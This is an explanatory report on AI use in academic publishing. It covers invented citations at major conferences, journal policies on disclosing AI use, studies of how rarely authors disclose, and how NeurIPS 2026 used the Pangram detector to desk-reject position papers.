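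ICLR treated reviewers more leniently than it had threatened to. In the earlier announcement, the organisers had warned that people who posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have their own papers desk-rejected. According to the retrospective, ICLR ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which ones both rated as entirely LLM-generated. Area chairs then treated that rating as one possible sign of a low-quality review. ICLR will remove reviewers from its pool if area chairs repeatedly flagged their reviews as poor. The organisers said they didn't want to punish someone who had made reasonable judgements but used an LLM to help with the writing.

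ICLR had also promised to report openly on the rejected papers and irresponsible reviewers. It says it desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions, about 4%, for violations of all kinds, but it doesn't say how many were rejected for invented references or how many reviewers it penalised. ICML's organisers published the number of reviewers they caught and the number of papers they rejected, so their enforcement is much easier to assess.

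The other available number comes from GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software and later worked for ICLR. It found invented references in 50 of the 300 ICLR submissions it had scanned. The 300 were probably not a typical sample, since GPTZero itself expected to find only hundreds of such papers, and the same rate across the whole conference would mean more than 3,000. That would be about four times as many papers as ICLR desk-rejected for all reasons.

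### Invented references in accepted papers

Peer reviewers often miss these references. GPTZero later checked more than 4,000 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that GPTZero found more than 100 invented citations across at least 53 of them. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper, and NeurIPS had told them to flag hallucinations.

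In its response, the NeurIPS board announced no penalties and said that the papers' content was "not necessarily invalidated", because an author might have given an LLM part of a real reference and asked it to fill in the rest. Dietterich takes almost the opposite view, that one unchecked hallucination means "we can't trust anything in the paper". Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, estimated that about half of the papers with invented citations were probably AI-generated or involved heavy AI use. If he is right, the other half were mostly human work with carelessly prepared bibliographies. An invented reference is therefore good evidence that nobody checked it, but it doesn't reliably show how much of the paper came from an AI.

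Fake references do some harm even when a paper's results are sound. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) points out that readers can't verify a claim attributed to a source that doesn't exist, and that researchers waste time searching for the source.

ACL's organisers were much stricter than the NeurIPS board. During final checks for their 2026 conference, they found that more than 100 accepted papers cited non-existent literature. Software flagged the references, senior organisers confirmed by hand that they were fake, and ACL rejected the papers even though some authors might already have made travel plans. ACL later decided that authors would have to resubmit through the normal process.

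The problem had been growing for some time. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from the language-technology conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one invented reference, and half of those came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference in the study.

Smaller fields have fewer cases, and confirming them takes a lot of work. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as hallucinated after manual checks. Confirmed cases at SIGCSE TS, a conference in that field, rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

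Publishers have been slower to act on published papers. A *Lancet* audit by Topaz and colleagues found more than 4,000 fabricated references in about 2,800 biomedical papers, and publishers had not retracted about 98.4% of the flagged papers, according to Particle News. NeurIPS (2026) reserves the right in its *Main Track Handbook* to investigate ethics violations after publication and revoke a paper's published status.

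### How SocArXiv saves its moderators' time

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, once accepted almost everything. In November 2025, it stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months to relieve its volunteer moderators and write a policy. It published its *AI Policy* (2026) on 8 March.

Unlike arXiv, SocArXiv limits what AI may contribute to a paper. Authors may use AI for translation, copy-editing, data analysis and literature searches if they disclose and document it. They may not use AI-generated text verbatim or submit papers whose only human contribution is the prompts.

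SocArXiv's moderators may put a doubtful paper on hold and move on to ones that "look more human-generated", without having to prove that AI generated it. The policy lists warning signs, including grand theories without evidence, fanciful equations, and many short sections full of bullet points. It also excludes some kinds of weak paper, such as literature overviews that add nothing to scholarship, whether or not AI wrote them. Moderators can also reject a paper if its disclosure of AI use is implausible.

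Philip Cohen, SocArXiv's director, wrote that the moderators insist on human judgement and won't join "a technological arms race". He promised that they would strive for fairness, but not that they would apply the policy as consistently as an algorithm. This saves time but is unfair to some honest authors. A sociologist who writes in short sections and bullet points may wait longer than one who doesn't, though authors can appeal a rejection. Such mistakes probably do less harm at SocArXiv than at a funder or a university, because an author it turns away can post the paper somewhere else.

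### A correct paper that its author barely understands

Suppose Farah asks an AI agent to find something publishable in a public dataset. The agent chooses a question, runs the analysis and writes the paper. Every reference is real and the result is correct. Farah reads the paper twice, discloses what the agent did and submits it, but she can't explain why the agent chose the statistical method it used.

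Under an output rule, Farah has done nothing wrong, because the paper has no fault to punish. ICLR does tell authors to verify whatever an LLM contributes, but nobody would know from an error-free paper that Farah couldn't verify the LLM's work.

Some people would be happy with this outcome. Readers want true results, and rejecting one because of how Farah got it leaves them worse off. Minge Xie's view that editors should judge a paper on its merit partly supports this outcome, but he also wanted authors to own the intellectual work, and Farah hardly does.

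Mirończuk's standard would count against her more clearly. It doesn't require her to be able to do the analysis unaided, but she must be able to defend the paper's claims, not just approve the final text. If another researcher asks whether the result depends on the choice of method, she will have to go back to the agent. She would also have submitted the paper just as confidently if it had been wrong. People who care about the contribution line will see an output rule as abandoning it here, because the rule allows an AI to do all of the research if it does it well.

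Better tools will make this more common. The librarian Aaron Tay reports that research tools which retrieve real papers and verify citations with code almost never invent references. They can still cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support, and a database search won't reveal that error.

SocArXiv received a paper somewhat like Farah's while it was working out its policy. The work was dull but coherent, and the citations appeared to be real. AI tools had written the code, helped with the literature search and statistics, and drafted almost all of the text. The author claimed to have chosen the question, interpreted the results and checked every citation. The final policy bans verbatim AI text, which would apparently exclude such a paper. But the moderators knew how this one was produced only because the author disclosed it at the end of the paper.

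## The duty to disclose AI use

SocArXiv's moderators knew where that paper came from because its author told them. Most journals try to make such openness routine by requiring disclosure, a statement of whether and how an author or reviewer used AI.

Readers want this information for several reasons, and each calls for different details, so a bare "we used ChatGPT" helps very little. If a model processed the data, anyone repeating the study needs to know which model it was and what it did. If a model suggested the hypothesis, readers need to know so that they don't credit the authors with it. A reader who learns that a model drafted the literature review might check the references more carefully.

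The duty to disclose AI use is separate from permission to use it. JAMA prohibits authors from drafting opinion articles with AI, so an author who discloses doing so has still broken the rule. At other journals, an author can break the rules by not disclosing a use that the journal would have allowed. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* requires authors to state which elements of the work AI generated, and leaves editors and reviewers to judge whether that use was appropriate. The society doesn't have to list acceptable tasks in advance, but authors have to disclose their use before they know whether it will be accepted.

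Mirończuk points out that even a complete disclosure doesn't show that the author understood the work. Farah disclosed everything her agent did but couldn't defend its choice of method.

### What ICMJE asks for

In January 2026, ICMJE added a section on AI that covers authors, reviewers and editors. According to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should require authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI to produce the work. Authors who used it should describe how in the cover letter and, where applicable, in the paper. They should name the tool and its purpose, and may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. ICMJE considers AI grammar correction generally acceptable but doesn't exempt it from disclosure.

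ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* tells reviewers to follow the journal's AI policy or ask permission before using AI, and then to disclose the use to the journal. This rule is stricter than disclosure alone, and it makes sense because a reviewer who uploads a confidential manuscript can't undo the upload by disclosing it later.

Editors should ask authors about AI use, and ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* warns them to be "vigilant that authors may not disclose AI use when queried". It doesn't explain how editors could detect undisclosed use. Journals that use AI for copy-editing should also disclose this in their information for authors.

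### How publishers revised their rules in 2026

In an Oxford University Press (OUP) survey of more than 2,600 researchers, 74% were unclear about what they were supposed to disclose, according to Heaton's *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026). Only 36% kept records of their AI use during their research, so many of the rest would have to write a disclosure from memory. One respondent tried to "make sure my AI use is undetectable" because they weren't sure what to disclose.

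OUP announced revised guidelines in September 2026. It expects book and article authors to be open about any significant use of AI, and it now has a policy outlining what to disclose in journal manuscripts. A longer disclosure form could have drawbacks, because the group of researchers that the survey's analysts identified as having benefited most from AI was also the most worried about the paperwork of disclosing it.

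The *American Journal of Political Science* requires disclosure of any use of AI in preparing the manuscript or in the research behind it. Reiter and Berinsky (2026), in *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*, tell authors to describe the specific tasks they used AI for, both in the paper and in a questionnaire at submission. The questionnaire probably matters more than it seems to, because an author who wants to hide AI use has to lie on it, which is harder to excuse than leaving a sentence out of the paper.

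PLOS, a non-profit publisher of open-access journals, has also updated its policies. *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge, 2026) introduced the changes on 2 December to give authors, reviewers and readers more clarity about AI use and disclosure. Under the earlier rule, as summarized in *PLOS AI Guidelines* by the editing company Enago, authors already had to identify the tools, specify which parts of the work the tools affected and explain how they had validated the output. The last requirement at least covers checking, which most disclosure rules leave out.

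In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*, 2026), Trattner argues that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which of their choices it shaped. He wants researchers to keep a short record of those choices as they work.

### Did policies change what authors do?

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, collected the AI policies of 5,114 highly ranked journals and analysed about 5.2 million papers that these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI and 2 allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

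Nobody could check 5.2 million papers one by one, so He and Bu estimated AI use in whole groups of papers from the adjectives in their abstracts. The method treats the abstracts as a mixture of human and AI text:

observed frequency of a word = (1 − α) × its frequency in human text + α × its frequency in AI text

Here α is the share of AI text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "intricate" appears once per 1,000 abstracts in human writing and 21 times in AI writing. If it appears 5 times per 1,000 abstracts this month, α is 20%. He and Bu did this for all the adjectives together, choosing the α that made the observed frequencies most likely. This can work fairly well for a large group of papers and still be useless for a single paper, since plenty of people write "intricate" without AI.

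The estimated share of AI text rose from 2023 onwards at about the same rate in journals with and without policies, and He and Bu found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Two other word-based methods produced nearly the same trend, while a commercial detector run on a small sample of abstracts agreed less closely. Growth was fastest in the physical sciences and in countries where English isn't the main language.

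This doesn't show that bans fail. Only 27 journals had one, too few to analyse separately, so He and Bu grouped them with the journals that required disclosure. Nearly 97% of journals allowed AI for writing and editing according to their stated policies, and authors had no obvious reason to use less of it in those journals. He and Bu also couldn't distinguish polishing from ghostwriting, so they couldn't test whether rules that allow only polishing work.

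He and Bu's numbers on disclosure are more damaging, because most of the policies require disclosure. They obtained the full text of 164,579 papers, of which 75,172 had appeared since 2023. Only 76 of these later papers, about 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. For the first quarter of 2025, they put the ratio of estimated AI use to disclosure at about 40 to 1, which implies an AI share of roughly 17%.

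The ratio is rough. Since the estimate describes pooled text, 17% could mean that AI wrote all of the text in 17% of the abstracts, or a third of the text in about half of them, in which case far more papers would have something to disclose. But some of that text may be light polishing, which some journals exempt.

### Disclosures that a text search misses

He and Bu counted disclosures of AI use in the methods and acknowledgements sections. Software searched for terms such as "ChatGPT", and an LLM then judged whether each passage disclosed AI help with writing. The count leaves out authors who disclosed AI use only in a cover letter or an online submission form, or only for tasks other than writing.

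Journals don't agree on where a disclosure should go, which makes disclosures harder to find. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* looked at 32 journals relevant to orthopaedics. Of the 29 with AI policies, 28 required disclosure. Eleven wanted it in the methods section and four in a separate section, while others wanted it in the cover letter or in several places, or didn't specify.

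Medical journals that ask authors about AI use get more disclosures. The 13 JAMA Network journals ask everyone who submits a manuscript whether they used AI. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts submitted between September 2023 and May 2025, with the rate rising from 1.6% to 4.2%. The final rate is about ten times what He and Bu found in published papers in early 2025, although the journals differ and many submitted manuscripts are never published. A text search therefore probably misses many disclosures, but even 4.2% is far below 17%.

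He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy. Some papers in their sample may have been written before their journal had any rule, because papers take months to appear. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* reports an average lag of about 188 days between submission and publication in that field.

A critic named Wang raised these problems in *PNAS*, which published the final version of the study, and argued that snapshots of policies can't establish that the policies failed. *Reply to Wang* (He and Bu, 2026) conceded most of the limitations, which He and Bu had already listed, but stood by the word "fail". They had not tried to measure the effect of adopting a policy at each journal, and they argued that a disclosure readers can't see gives the public no transparency. They are right about readers, but an editor who learns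 about AI use from a cover letter can still act on it, so private disclosures count if the aim is to enforce a limit.

### What computer scientists disclose

Disclosure is much more common in computer science. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found AI disclosure statements in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 and 64% of those submitted to ICLR 2026. Some ICLR authors used the statement to declare that they did not use AI, so fewer than 64% disclosed using it, but theuptake of disclosure is still far above 0.1%. These papers are more recent than most of He and Bu's, their authors know the tools well, and both conferences had established disclosure policies.

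Of 65 leading computer science conferences, 30 had no guidelines on disclosing AI use. Of the 35 that did, 29 borrowed heavily from the policies of professional societies. The four main societies had revised their policies between one and four times since early 2023, mostly in minor ways, while AI tools changed a great deal. None of the four gave specific guidance on what a disclosure statement should include.

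Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists how necessary disclosure is for 21 research tasks, on a scale from 1 (unnecessary) to 5 (always necessary). The average rating was 2.95. Respondents thought authors should usually disclose using AI to generate synthetic data, develop theoretical models or propose hypotheses. They rarely saw a need to disclose help with readability, finding literature, formatting references or suggesting a structure for the paper. Drafting parts of the paper fell in between. For every task, they thought disclosure was more necessary if the AI had done most of the work under loose supervision.

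This suggests that many researchers care more about AI's contribution to the ideas than to the wording. A disclosure rule aimed mainly at generated text would leave out the information they most want.

The 13,867 statements that Mohapatra and Pruthi analysed don't match these preferences. Authors most often disclosed polishing text and editing code. Respondents consistently expected authors to declare that they take responsibility for AI-assisted work, but 98% of EMNLP statements and 77% of ICLR statements left this out. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a standard template, with disclosure mandatory for some tasks, recommended for others and optional for the rest.

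Most of these authors may have used AI only for polishing, or they may have mentioned the harmless uses and left out the others. A disclosure statement can't show which is true, because its only evidence is the author's word.

### Why authors stay silent

In OUP's survey, 44% of researchers worried that disclosing AI use would make others think less of their work. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) also emphasised this worry in explaining He and Bu's result. In *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, Li (2026) blames the policies, which set detailed duties for authors but rarely include guidance for reviewers on interpreting disclosures. A reviewer who dislikes AI can mark a paper down for a use that the journal allows.

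Experiments suggest that the fear is partly justified. Mirończuk describes one by Niszczota and Conway (2023), in which 402 Americans judged researchers who had delegated part of a project to either an LLM or a PhD student. Participants considered delegating to the LLM less moral, trusted the researcher less with future projects and expected less accurate results. But the participants were members of the public, and nobody told them whether the researcher had checked the LLM's work, so an editor or reviewer might react differently.

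A 2026 experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, which Mohapatra and Pruthi summarise, had more encouraging results. Readers gave the highest clarity ratings to abstracts labelled as human-written and LLM-edited, and the lowest quality and trust ratings to those labelled as entirely LLM-written. Readers speculated about the origin of abstracts that had no disclosure, and adding a disclosure increased trust.

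If these results hold for reviewers, an author who used AI lightly risks little by disclosing it, while one who used it heavily risks a lot. The people whose disclosures would be most informative therefore have the strongest reason not to disclose.

Suppose, for example, that disclosing heavy AI use lowers a paper's chance of acceptance by two percentage points, an expected loss of 0.02 papers. Suppose also that an author who stays silent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting caught, and that the punishment is as bad as losing ten papers. The expected loss from staying silent is then 0.01 papers, half the loss from disclosing. A journal could reverse this by catching more people, punishing them more harshly or treating honest authors better. An AI lab that had to report its own AI use would face a similar choice.

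### Penalties for undeclared use

The formal penalty for failing to disclose AI use is already severe. COPE lists undisclosed AI involvement among the misrepresentations that justify retraction, along with identity theft and fraud by paper mills, the businesses that produce fake research for sale. Retraction Watch reports that if an investigation will take several months, COPE recommends an expression of concern, a notice warning readers about a possible problem.

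Journals can also publish a correction, but Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* reserves that for small errors that don't affect the conclusions or involve misconduct. Using AI to polish a sound paper without disclosing it would seem to fit that description, yet the article lists undisclosed AI use among the grounds for retraction. ICMJE gives editors more discretion. It says nondisclosure "may require corrective action", and editors may treat it as misconduct in some circumstances. Treating it as misconduct could also affect the author's other work, since ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* warns editors not to assume that a fraudulent author's earlier papers are valid.

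In *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), the publisher MDPI sorted the retractions that Retraction Watch had recorded for 2025 and reported that breaches associated with generative AI were among the problems. Such breaches can include invented references as well as failure to disclose AI use, so this isn't evidence that journals often retract papers for nondisclosure alone.

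He and Bu's estimates describe groups of papers, so editors can't use them to identify individual offenders. He and Bu also warn against using their measure to accuse anyone of misconduct. An editor needs evidence about a particular paper, such as an admission or a chatbot's remark left in the text. Careless authors are more likely to leave such evidence than careful ones.

Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that publishers should retract papers with clear improper AI use more promptly and stop exempting "light editing", which has no clear boundary. The researchers He and Bu had described authors' reluctance to disclose as a "cautious approach", but Glynn called it "a lie" and compared it to hiding a conflict of interest. That seems fair for an author who answers "no" on a form after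 an LLM drafted the paper, but harsh for someone who didn't realise that using AI to fix grammar counted, and OUP's survey suggests there are many such people. Ending the exemption would remove that excuse but also produce more of the statements that computer scientists consider least necessary.

PREreview, a platform where people publish reviews of preprints, sometimes finds reviews that seem to come from an AI but don't declare it. Sansing (2026), in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, writes that the platform wants a policy that makes AI use clear "without being punitive". PREreview has also noticed reviewers who declare their AI use properly but publish several reviews very quickly, and it still has to decide whether it wants those reviews.

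### Why keep asking?

Disclosure is worthwhile even if not everyone complies. Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, argues that a precise statement of what AI did, and who verified it, saves editors and reviewers time by showing them where to concentrate. Like Glynn, she compares disclosure to declaring a conflict of interest. Journals can't verify most of those declarations either, but still find them useful. She also reminds authors that an omission is harder to explain if it is discovered later.

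A disclosure rule also makes the editor's decision simpler when evidence of AI use does turn up. If an author denied using AI and a chat log shows otherwise, the editor needn't work out whether the help was substantive, because the false answer is an offence in itself. This works best when the journal asks everyone directly, as the JAMA Network does, and when the question is specific enough that an honest author can't get it wrong.

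Compliance also seems to be improving. The rate rose in He and Bu's sample and at the JAMA Network, and ICLR's 64% suggests that disclosure can become normal in a field. But nobody has shown that the policies caused the increase, and part of it could reflect the growth in AI use over each period.

Resnik and Hosseini, whose proposal Mirończuk summarises, would ask for less. They would make disclosure mandatory only if AI use was "intentional and substantial", meaning that it produced evidence, analysis or content that affects the conclusions, or directly shaped the text. Disclosing editing and brainstorming would be optional, and phrase suggestions wouldn't need a mention. Authors would have less paperwork, and readers fewer trivial statements to ignore. But authors would again have to decide what "substantial" means, and they would have most reason to hide the uses they still had to disclose.

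## Detecting AI use from the finished text

Organisers can try to detect heavy AI use that people won't disclose. In spring 2026, the chairs of one track of the NeurIPS conference ran a detector on every submission and rejected 178 papers without review. Whether this was fair depends on how the detector works, how often it is wrong, and whether it is wrong more often about the kind of people who submitted.

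### From text windows to a score

The chairs used Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram is a classifier, which means that it learned to separate human from AI text by training on many labelled examples of both. NeurIPS (2026) described how it scores a paper in *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*:

1. Pangram splits the text into windows of about 250 to 350 words.
2. It gives each window a probability of containing AI-generated text.
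3. It flags the window if that probability is above 0.75.
4. The paper's score is the percentage of windows it flagged.

A 6,000-word paper has about 20 windows, so it scores 90% if Pangram flags 18 of them. A flagged window can include human text, so the score doesn't mean AI wrote 90% of the words. It also doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the author used AI.

A threshold above 0.75 would produce fewer false positives but miss more AI text, and a lower one would do the opposite.

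A detector can also rate the same passage differently depending on the text around it. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) describes running one of his essays through Pangram after a reader accused him of using AI, which he denies. Pangram rated a section of about 300 words as 100% AI-written, with high confidence, but rated the whole 5,000-word essay, including that section, as 100% human. When he broke the section into smaller pieces, Pangram rated those as human too. A score for a short extract is therefore weak evidence, especially if an accuser chose the extract.

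A detector can analyze only an extract's wording, so it can't show who had the ideas, as with the five authors' identical paragraphs.

### How often detectors are wrong

The best AI detectors are now much better than the early ones, which had a poor reputation. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 passages from six genres, including news, novels and restaurant reviews. They matched human passages with passages generated by four leading models of the time.

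On medium and long passages, Pangram produced almost no false positives or false negatives. Two other commercial detectors, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, did less well. Both were unsuitable for passages under 50 words and struggled with "humanizers", tools that reword AI text to disguise it. Jabarian and Imas judged the fourth detector, the open-source model RoBERTa, unsuitable for high-stakes use.

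Detectors use different scales, so comparing them at an arbitrary threshold can mislead. Jabarian and Imas propose a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate that an institution will accept. They adjust each detector's threshold to stay under the cap, then measure how much AI text it still catches. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram caught AI text reliably. The six genres they tested did not include academic writing, though, so these results may not apply to conference papers.

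In *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica (2026) reviewed more recent tests. The research group Epoch AI found that the detector Pangram flagged none of 495 human passages as AI-written. Pangram caught all 297 AI passages that came from basic prompts, but missed 30 of 297 when the prompt asked the model to imitate a particular author. Karr and colleagues ran Pangram on 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT was available, and it flagged none of them. It flagged 14.9% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025, but this isn't an error rate, because nobody knows how many of those authors used AI.

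Pangram aims for about one false positive in 10,000 documents and accepts missing more AI text in return. In its own tests, it misses AI text about 40 times as often as it flags human text. The company also offered a bounty for false positives, and its chief executive says the first one anyone found among long texts from before 2020 was a poem that repeats the same six words four thousand times.

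Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, points out that a detector that calls everything human has no false positives, so a false positive rate means little without the rate at which the detector misses AI text. Some of Pangram's published case studies report only one of these rates. She is also suspicious of perfect scores, such as Pangram's zero false positives on 25,996 student essays, because they often mean the test is flawed, for example because the test essays were also in the training data.

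Jessica replies that a developer can make false positives very rare by setting a strict threshold, so a near-perfect result on human text isn't suspicious in itself. This seems right, and the tests by Epoch AI and by Jabarian and Imas measured both false positives and false negatives. But Bender's concern about training data still applies to the company's tests on public collections of essays, which produced some of the most reassuring results.

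### Non-native writers

The best-known objection to detectors is that they discriminate against people who learned English as a second language. It dates to a 2023 Stanford study in which James Zou and others concluded that the detectors of the time had this bias. The study used only 91 essays, from the TOEFL English exam, and did not test Pangram.

Later tests of Pangram found no such bias. In October 2026, the company reported zero false positives on 15,420 documents by students with English as a second language. According to Jessica, Pangram's false positive rates on other collections of non-native writing were barely higher than its overall rates. However, Pangram ran all of these large tests itself.

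After Pangram flagged several prize-winning stories by Black authors and critics called the software racist, outsiders ran some smaller checks of it on African writers' work. The journalist Vauhini Vara ran 25 earlier winners of the Caine Prize for African Writing through Pangram, which rated them all fully human. Tuhin Chakrabarty tested 187 recent books by African authors and found one in which Pangram flagged at least 1% of the text. Published fiction is quite different from a conference paper by a researcher writing in a second language, so an independent test on academic writing would still be useful.

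Even an unbiased detector can put non-native writers at a disadvantage. People who find it hard to write in English have more reason to use AI for translation or rewriting, so a detector that correctly identifies AI wording will flag them more often than native speakers with equally original ideas. In this case the disadvantage comes from the rule, so a more accurate detector wouldn't remove it.

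### Estimating how much AI changed

Some tools try to measure how much AI has edited a text instead of classifying it as human or AI. Pangram's EditLens rates text on a scale from fully human to fully AI-generated, with grades of AI editing and assistance in between. The company used reviews from ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT, as a control and says that EditLens never rated fully human text as fully AI-generated, or the reverse.

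Pangram then ran EditLens on the papers and reviews for ICLR 2026. EditLens rated 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half. It detected less AI use in the papers, rating 61% as mostly human-written and 9% as more than 50% AI content, although ICLR had already removed some fully AI-generated papers.

Such grades could help with rules like ICML's Policy B, because a low grade would suggest that a reviewer had used an LLM only for the permitted polishing. Intermediate grades are harder to interpret, because a reviewer who writes a rough critique and has an LLM rewrite every sentence may get the same grade as one who has an LLM write the critique and then rewrites parts of it by hand.

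### What NeurIPS asked of position papers

A position paper argues for a view about what people should do, whereas most machine learning papers report a result. The NeurIPS 2026 call for position papers (deadline 6 May) allowed authors to use AI in their research, but the paper itself had to be "substantially" written by people, with AI used only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes to the main text". Authors had to describe their AI use at submission and attest that they had followed the rule. Breaking this commitment could lead to desk rejection, but the call did not mention a detector. The main conference had a different policy on LLMs.

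With its standard windows, Pangram gave 273 of 969 submissions (28.2%) a score of 100%. This surprised the chairs, who had expected false positives in fewer than one paper in a thousand. They compared the results with those for papers from another NeurIPS track, on datasets and evaluations, and from FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

| Papers | Number | Scored 50% or more | Scored 90% or more | Scored 100% |
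|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 (sample) | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 (sample) | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

(The chairs give the number of 2026 position papers as 969 in their text and 971 in this comparison.)

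The FAccT papers resemble position papers in style and content, and those from 2022 predate ChatGPT. If Pangram simply misclassified this kind of argumentative writing as AI text, it should have flagged some of them. The increase within each NeurIPS track from 2025 to 2026 is also hard to explain by genre, and more AI writing is a much simpler explanation. Researchers who read AI text all day may be starting to write like it, but it's hard to believe that this could raise the share of datasets papers scoring 90% or more from 0.8% to 9.3% in a year.

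### Why smaller windows lowered the scores

The chairs worried that a large window might exaggerate AI use. Suppose a 300-word window contains 200 words written by an AI and 100 by a person. If Pangram flags the window, all 300 words count towards the score, and a paper made up of such windows scores 100%. If Pangram splits the same text into 100-word windows and classifies each one correctly, the paper scores 67%.

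The chairs therefore reran Pangram with windows of about 100 words. The share of position papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, and the share scoring 100% fell from 28.2% to 2.16%.

But a smaller window also gives the detector less evidence, so it misses more AI text. The chairs tested this on ten position papers written entirely by ChatGPT. With the standard windows, all ten scored 100%. With 100-word windows, they averaged 91%, and only seven reached 90%. With 50-word windows, they averaged 61.8% and none reached 90%, so the chairs chose 100-word windows.

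These ten papers give a rough idea of how much of the drop came from missed AI text. If all the papers that originally scored 90% or more had been pure ChatGPT output, about 70% of them should have stayed above that level. That would be 30% of submissions, but the actual figure was 12.7%. Many of the papers that fell below 90% were therefore probably a mixture of human and AI text, although ten papers from one chatbot are too few to be sure.

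### Testing permitted and forbidden uses

The chairs also had to find out whether Pangram would flag authors who had used AI only as the rule allowed. They took ten FAccT papers from 2022, extracted a random 100-word passage from each, and had GPT-5.5 process the passages in various ways. They sorted the uses into three groups:

- **Clearly allowed:** proofreading, and light copy-editing for clarity and concision.
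- **Borderline:** heavy line editing, reorganising the argument without changing its ideas, translation, and several rounds of alternating human and AI edits.
- **Clearly forbidden:** writing a passage from a one-sentence plan, changing the claims or reasoning, writing an original passage from a topic or instructions, and AI writing that a person then lightly edited.

Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses but none of the permissible ones, apparently including the borderline ones. In another test, the chairs deleted the end of each passage and had the model complete it. Pangram never flagged a passage when the model had written 20% or less of it.

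This is encouraging, but ten passages can't establish a low error rate. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged 26% of light copy-edits, it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the ten (0.74^10). The result for borderline uses is also a bit surprising. Jessica says Pangram is designed to detect who wrote the words, so it will flag human text if an author lets an AI rewrite it rather than only correct errors. If she is right, an author who asked for "light editing" and got a thorough rewrite could have failed the test without meaning to break the rule.

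### Who lost their papers

The chairs then combined the scores with other information about the authors.

| Outcome | Score | Further condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected without appeal | 90% or more | None | 77 |
| Rejected without appeal | 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them scoring this high, or had another desk-rejected paper | 79 |
| Rejected without appeal | 50% or more | The authors declared that they had not used AI, or declared nothing | 22 |
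| Asked for proof | 80% to just under 90% | None | 123 |

In all, the chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4% of submissions), with no appeal under standard circumstances. For another 123 papers (12.7%), they required proof of compliance by 15 June, mainly a version history.

The thresholds were more lenient than these totals might suggest. With the smaller windows, 62.3% of submissions, or about 600 papers, scored at least 50%. Roughly half of those papers faced no penalty because they scored below 80% and their authors had declared some AI use.

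For a paper in that range, failing to disclose AI use was therefore riskier than disclosing it, which is unusual for a disclosure rule. But authors didn't know this when they submitted, so it can't have influenced what they declared. If the chairs used the same policy again, authors would have a good reason to declare some AI use even if they hadn't used any.

### How many innocent papers?

Suppose that all 969 submissions had complied with the rule. The number of false positives would then be:

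969 × 0.1% ≈ 1 paper

969 × 2% ≈ 19 papers

The lower rate is the upper limit that the chairs took from earlier tests of Pangram. Both rates are far too low to explain all 178 rejections. For all of them to be mistakes, Pangram would have to be wrong about more than 18% of papers, and the tests give no evidence of that. So Pangram was probably right about most of the rejected papers.

But the difference between one wrongly rejected paper and 19 matters a great deal to the authors, and the published tests can't show which number is closer to the truth. None of the 159 FAccT papers from 2022 scored 50% or more. This would happen about 20% of the time if the true false positive rate were 1%, and about 4% of the time if it were 2%. A rate well above 2% is therefore unlikely, but the result can't show that the rate is as low as 0.1%.

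The rate that matters is the one among compliant authors in this track in 2026, and nobody has measured it. These authors could legitimately use AI for copy-editing, which nobody did in early 2022, and some may also have picked up phrases from AI text. But a paper usually needed a score of 80% or more to get into trouble, so a few mistakes about individual windows wouldn't have been enough. That protection is weaker if the mistakes share a cause, because an author whose natural style resembles an LLM's could trigger the detector on every page.

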